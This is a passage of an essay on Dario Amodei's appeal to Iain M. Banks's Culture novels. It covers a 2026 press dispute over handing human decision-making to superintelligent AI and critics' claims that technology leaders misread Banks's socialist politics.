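People can admire a society's values without wanting its form of government. For example, they can praise Frederick the Great of Prussia for his unusual religious tolerance without wanting an absolute monarchy. Amodei praises the Culture's principles and values without mentioning the Minds, so the passage alone doesn't commit him to their rule.

It's harder to say whether the Culture would keep its values without the Minds ruling it. Jacobs thinks nobody can understand its philosophy without understanding the technology of the Minds. The Culture's citizens can easily be generous because nothing important runs out, and they can punish a murderer mildly because a drone can prevent another killing. Amodei could reply that powerful AI might provide the same plenty while humans kept control of the government. That may be possible, but it would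 be a different society from Banks's, so the Culture's success in the novels would be poor evidence that it could work.

### The handover dispute of 2026

In November 2026 Amodei had to say more directly whether AI should govern. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere objected to such a "handover". Her evidence included the economic passage in his 2024 essay, with its condition about human values, and an interview in which he wanted to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to "surrender human free will", but Axios stood by its story. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control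 over to AI*, reported that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. By that standard he would have to reject government by the Minds, however well they governed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, added that he distinguished governing from particular tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often favours more automation.

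Banks and the Culture seem to have played no part in this dispute, and none of the best-known contributions mentions them in its opening. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, wrote two weeks before the Axios story, so she wasn't answering Amodei's denial. She asked what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity would get to consent to one. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, said one could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and thought other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argued that building machines to replace people can't be democratic when nobody voted for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. But he thought that most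 AI companies had no better plan than handover, and that every alternative he knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

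## Why do critics say that technology leaders misread Banks?

Banks was a socialist, and several of the best-known fans of the Culture are billionaires. Most critics who say technology leaders misread him begin with this mismatch. Few of them write mainly about Amodei, who uses the novels differently from the other leaders, and only some of their criticisms apply to him.

### Banks's politics

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks wrote that he believed a planned economy could be more productive than one left to market forces, and "more morally desirable", though he knew this view was unfashionable. The blog A Very Public Sociologist reprinted the passage as *Iain Banks on Life after Capitalism* (2013). Banks called the market "a good example of evolution in action", since it tries everything and keeps what works. He thought this might be a morally acceptable way to manage resources, as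 long as nobody treated a sentient creature purely as a resource. But he considered the market crude and "essentially blind", and he doubted that anyone could reform it enough without crippling the efficiency people praise it for.

The Culture, by contrast, exploits nobody. Any work humans choose to do is more like play or a hobby. Banks added that the Culture doesn't exploit its machines either. He thought that people, and the kind of conscious machines that would happily cooperate with them, hate to feel either exploited or useless, so the Culture offers them as much supervisory work as they want.

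He was just as direct in interviews. The researcher Jude Roberts, interviewing him for the magazine Strange Horizons, asked whether the politics of the Culture novels were Scottish. He said he would like to think they were "generally socialist or communitarian". He also said he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and asked which bit of "not having private property" its supporters had missed. According to *Left Banks*, a page on his official website, he cut up his passport in 2003 and posted it to Tony Blair in protest at the invasion of Iraq. In *The big idea* (2025), a Guardian essay that Andrew Pam reposted, the political writer Sam Freedman wrote that Banks could never understand why right-wing fans liked novels that so obviously attacked their worldview.

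Banks's opinion of markets is relevant to Amodei's closing passage. Amodei takes from *The Player of Games* the idea that competition defeats itself, and he has in mind the kind that rules a militaristic empire. Banks had similar doubts about competition between companies. A reader who knew this might ask why a contest between firms to build powerful AI would turn out better than a contest for the throne of Azad. Amodei doesn't address this question in his closing paragraphs.

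### Other admirers among technology leaders

Other technology leaders cited Banks before Amodei did. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading project, A Year of Books. In June 2018 Elon Musk, who had already named two of SpaceX's landing ships after Culture starships, wrote on Twitter that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Also in 2018, Jeff Bezos called the series "a huge personal favorite" when Amazon planned to adapt it for television, but the project fell through in 2020. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a 2020 podcast that the novels represent how the universe would look once humanity has built AI and lives alongside it.

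The evidence is weaker for Sam Altman of OpenAI. Boucher and McAvan list him among the declared readers of Banks at the start of their article, but later say only that commentators often connect OpenAI's vision with the Culture.

In a 2021 essay that the Deccan Herald carried, the historian Jill Lepore found it weird that "Muskism", her name for an extravagant form of capitalism, should draw on stories that indict capitalism. This is puzzling, but most of the technology leaders' statements about Banks commit them to very little. Bezos said he liked some books, and Zuckerberg recommended one. Critics have concentrated on Musk because he went further and used Banks as a label for his own politics.

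Amodei uses the novels differently, drawing a general argument about values from a single plot. He also leaves out the Culture's AIs altogether, whereas Hassabis values the novels as a picture of life with advanced AI.

### The first reactions to Amodei's essay

On 24 October 2024, daHIFI (2024) shared the essay on MetaFilter, a discussion site where Banks is a favourite. The post's title, *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right*, imitates a Culture ship's name, and the post quoted Amodei's explanation of why the Culture's values win.

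Most commenters over the next day or so were hostile. Pope Guilty wrote that the essay and the Culture novels were related only in that "they're both fiction". This was mainly a judgement about Anthropic, whose work the commenter considered fraudulent. AI progress since then has made that belief much harder to hold.

A commenter called audi alteram partem made a more careful objection, contrasting Banks's remarks on markets and exploitation with an industry that they thought was using AI to deskill and discipline workers. They wished a drone could show chief executives the misery behind their wealth, much as Flere-Imsaho takes Gurgeh on a tour in the novel. They also distrusted Amodei's idea that punishments should be consistent and systematic, because they thought it could support "virtual hells", the simulated places of torture in Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010).

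Members of the thread then argued about whether the Culture itself exploits anyone. One said that outsiders suffer appallingly so that its citizens can live in paradise. Pope Guilty and others replied that the Culture needs nothing from other societies and meddles with them only because it is certain that its way of life is better. People who despised Amodei's essay and clearly knew the novels well still couldn't agree on what the novels show, which makes it harder to accuse him of missing an obvious lesson. Another member thought it natural for people who want technology to advance as fast as possible to find inspiration in Banks, because his work seems so optimistic about technology.

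Ralph Losey, the lawyer who wrote the commentary for EDRM, was much friendlier. He called the essay a breath of fresh air and rejected the cynics who saw it only as a sales pitch. He had reread *The Player of Games* and recognised the two ship names that Musk had borrowed, but he didn't discuss the book's politics. Apart from the names, he mentioned the book only as an example, along with *Star Trek*, of a future in which nobody has to work. Losey and the MetaFilter members chose to respond, so their comments don't show what most readers made of the passage.

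### Boucher and McAvan's argument

Boucher and McAvan, two literary scholars at Deakin University in Australia, made the charge in much more detail in the journal *tripleC* in February 2026. They read the Culture novels as deeply ambivalent. Banks prefers the Culture to its enemies, but he gives its critics some very good lines. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Horza, who has sided with the Culture's enemies, tells one of its agents that machines rule her people. In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller complains that the Culture's citizens have removed every danger from their lives and now find life so hollow that they recreate the dangers artificially. Banks leaves the reader to decide how much of this is right.

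Boucher and McAvan then describe a view, which they find across Silicon Valley, that actions should be judged by their effects on the very distant future. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives. If every life counts equally, the 10¹⁰ people likely to be alive in the middle of this century make up one part in 10⁴⁸ of the total. By this arithmetic, almost any harm to living people could look minor compared with a better chance of reaching that future.

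These critics also expect the harm to come before any abundance. They cite projections that AI could put 30 to 40 per cent of white-collar workers out of work during the decade when companies adopt it. They doubt that AI will permanently replace mental labour, but think it will make such labour much cheaper and disrupt many lives. People find this disruption easier to accept if they believe that abundance will follow.

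Boucher and McAvan argue that the Culture makes that belief attractive, and that Special Circumstances provides the excuse by doing harm on behalf of a tolerant society. They compare this to the "state of exception" described by Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who held that a sovereign may suspend the normal rules in an emergency. In their view, technology leaders miss Banks's irony and read the novels as blueprints that justify doing harm now for the sake of later good.

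Their main example is Musk, who named his family office Excession after Banks's 1996 novel. In the book, some of the Minds trick a cruel species called the Affront into a war so that the Culture can defeat it. The Excession, a mysterious object from a more advanced civilisation, doesn't treat the Culture the way the Culture treats the Affront. Boucher and McAvan say Musk misses the irony of this contrast.

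The evidence for this last step is weak, because the name of an office shows that Musk likes a book but not what he thinks the book permits. Boucher and McAvan are also careless with some details. They trace the names of Musk's ships to *Excession*, though Losey had found them in *The Player of Games*. They also say that a marshal fires the shot that kills the emperor of Azad, but in the novel the emperor fires it himself.

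Their conclusion also complicates the charge of misreading. They write that billionaires can use Banks because his novels do present digital intelligence as equal or superior to human life. If so, the billionaires have found something that is in the books, even if they have ignored the doubts Banks raised about it.

### How much of this applies to Amodei?

Boucher and McAvan discuss Amodei in only a few lines and get him partly wrong. They say he attributes the Culture's success to its use of AI, but he attributes it to "a million small decisions". They also report him as saying that the Culture exemplifies the "principles laid out here", which omits his "not unlike" and makes a loose comparison sound like a programme.

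The arithmetic about distant lives doesn't fit his essay either. He writes about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and most of his hopes are for people already alive, such as cancer patients or families in poor countries.

The idea of a licence comes closer to fitting Amodei. The plot he chose is a Special Circumstances operation, and he praises its outcome without mentioning the blackmail and threats behind it. His entente strategy would also use the threat of superior force for a good end, while offering other countries a share of AI's benefits. He also runs a company that builds a technology he considers dangerous, in the hope of a much better world. Special Circumstances reasons similarly when it endangers other people for a good result.

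But Special Circumstances depends on secrecy, whereas Amodei argues for his strategy in public, where people can reject it. He also writes that everyone, "including AI companies", must do their part to prevent the risks. Someone who thought the ends excused the harm would have less reason to insist on this.

Boucher and McAvan quote a 2017 remark by the journalist Timothy Cross that fits Amodei better than their own argument does. Cross called the Culture "a reassuring tonic" for self-doubting tech lords, because it has realised the promise of AI and avoided the pitfalls. Amodei spends much of his time warning about those pitfalls, so it makes sense that he would want to end a hopeful essay with a story about the Culture.

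### Criticism in the press

Critics mainly targeted Musk in 2025, when he had become a close ally of President Trump. In April, Literary Hub published Tobias Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, which discusses Musk and doesn't mention Amodei. Carroll points out that many people in the Culture change sex without fuss, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's views on gender. The Culture has little use for property, and one of its sayings is "Money is a sign of poverty". The villain of *Surface Detail* is an extremely rich man who rapes, tortures and enslaves people. Carroll thinks Musk grew attached to the idea of a spacefaring utopia and never looked closely at how it works.

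Only this last criticism applies easily to Amodei. He too says nothing about how the Culture works, though the few sentences he gives it at the end of a long essay leave little room to explain it.

In *Why does Elon Musk Love this Socialist Sci-Fi Series?* (Vox, May 2025), Constance Grady says that Banks, "a socialist and avowed hater of the super-rich", is an odd choice for tech billionaires such as Musk, Bezos and Zuckerberg. A critic in the online magazine Blood Knife similarly says that Bezos and Musk would be irrelevant in Banks's utopia. These are good reasons to find the admiration strange, but they concern the admirers' wealth and power, not whether Amodei has understood why Gurgeh wins.

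Amodei appears more often in criticism from 2026. In October, the Spanish magazine feature *La ciencia ficción que leyeron (y malinterpretaron) los tecnoligarcas* (Díez, 2026) included him in its discussion of the science fiction that "tech oligarchs" have read and misinterpreted. Its illustration shows him and six others as *Star Trek* characters.

Critics disagree about what the mistake is. Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, repeats the standing joke that technology billionaires read warnings as handbooks, but says Musk's case is more complicated because the Culture really is the utopia he claims to be building. Walter thinks Musk's class, and not only his money, stops him from seeing what else the Culture is. Rubin (2026), in *The Looting of Science Fiction*, recommends an essay by Ali Rıza Taşkale, who accuses technology leaders of grafting their own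 politics onto stories of a better future. If Walter is right that the Culture is a utopia, admiring it isn't a mistake in itself, and critics have to show what the admirer has overlooked. In Amodei's case, the strongest candidates are the Minds and the economy.

### Replies to the critics

Carroll concedes that he enjoys plenty of authors he disagrees with politically. A teacher who has led at least ten discussions of *The Player of Games* makes a similar point in the Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Apes do Read Banks, Elon, they Just Don't Understand Him* (2025). The teacher is scathing about Musk, but knows many people who love Orson Scott Card's novel *Speaker for the Dead* despite Card's "terrible views".

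A reader can value fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy, as Banks did, without sharing his socialist economics, and can even think that markets serve those values best. Banks would have disagreed about markets, but being wrong about economics wouldn't mean that Amodei had misread the novel.

Banks's opinions don't settle what his books mean, either. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) argued that he may have hated libertarians but built his fictional worlds on libertarian ideals, and called the series a "left-libertarian thought experiment". Raven, who follows Jacobs in reading the Culture as liberal, sets Banks's beliefs aside and treats the Culture as independent of him.

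*It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, from the free-market Adam Smith Institute, accepts that the Culture resembles the communism Marx predicted, but argues that capitalism is the way to reach it. The institute reasons that production has to keep becoming more efficient until scarcity ends, so entrepreneurs such as Musk and Bezos are bringing the Culture closer. It does wonder whether scarcity can ever end completely, since people want some goods precisely because others can't have them.

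This view wouldn't have satisfied Banks, who thought planning could be more productive than the market and objected to what markets do to people in the meantime. It is closer to the view of Amodei, who expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits of AI.

Amodei doesn't expect the present economic system to last, though. He compares the coming change to the shifts from hunting and gathering to farming and from feudalism to industry. Critics who contrast a socialist author with his capitalist admirers can easily miss that Banks and Amodei both see today's capitalism as temporary.

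They differ more over what might replace it. Banks's objection to markets covers every sentient creature, including machines. If the AI systems in Amodei's possible capitalist economy were sentient and their owners treated them purely as resources, that economy would be exploitative by Banks's standard, however generously it provided for humans.
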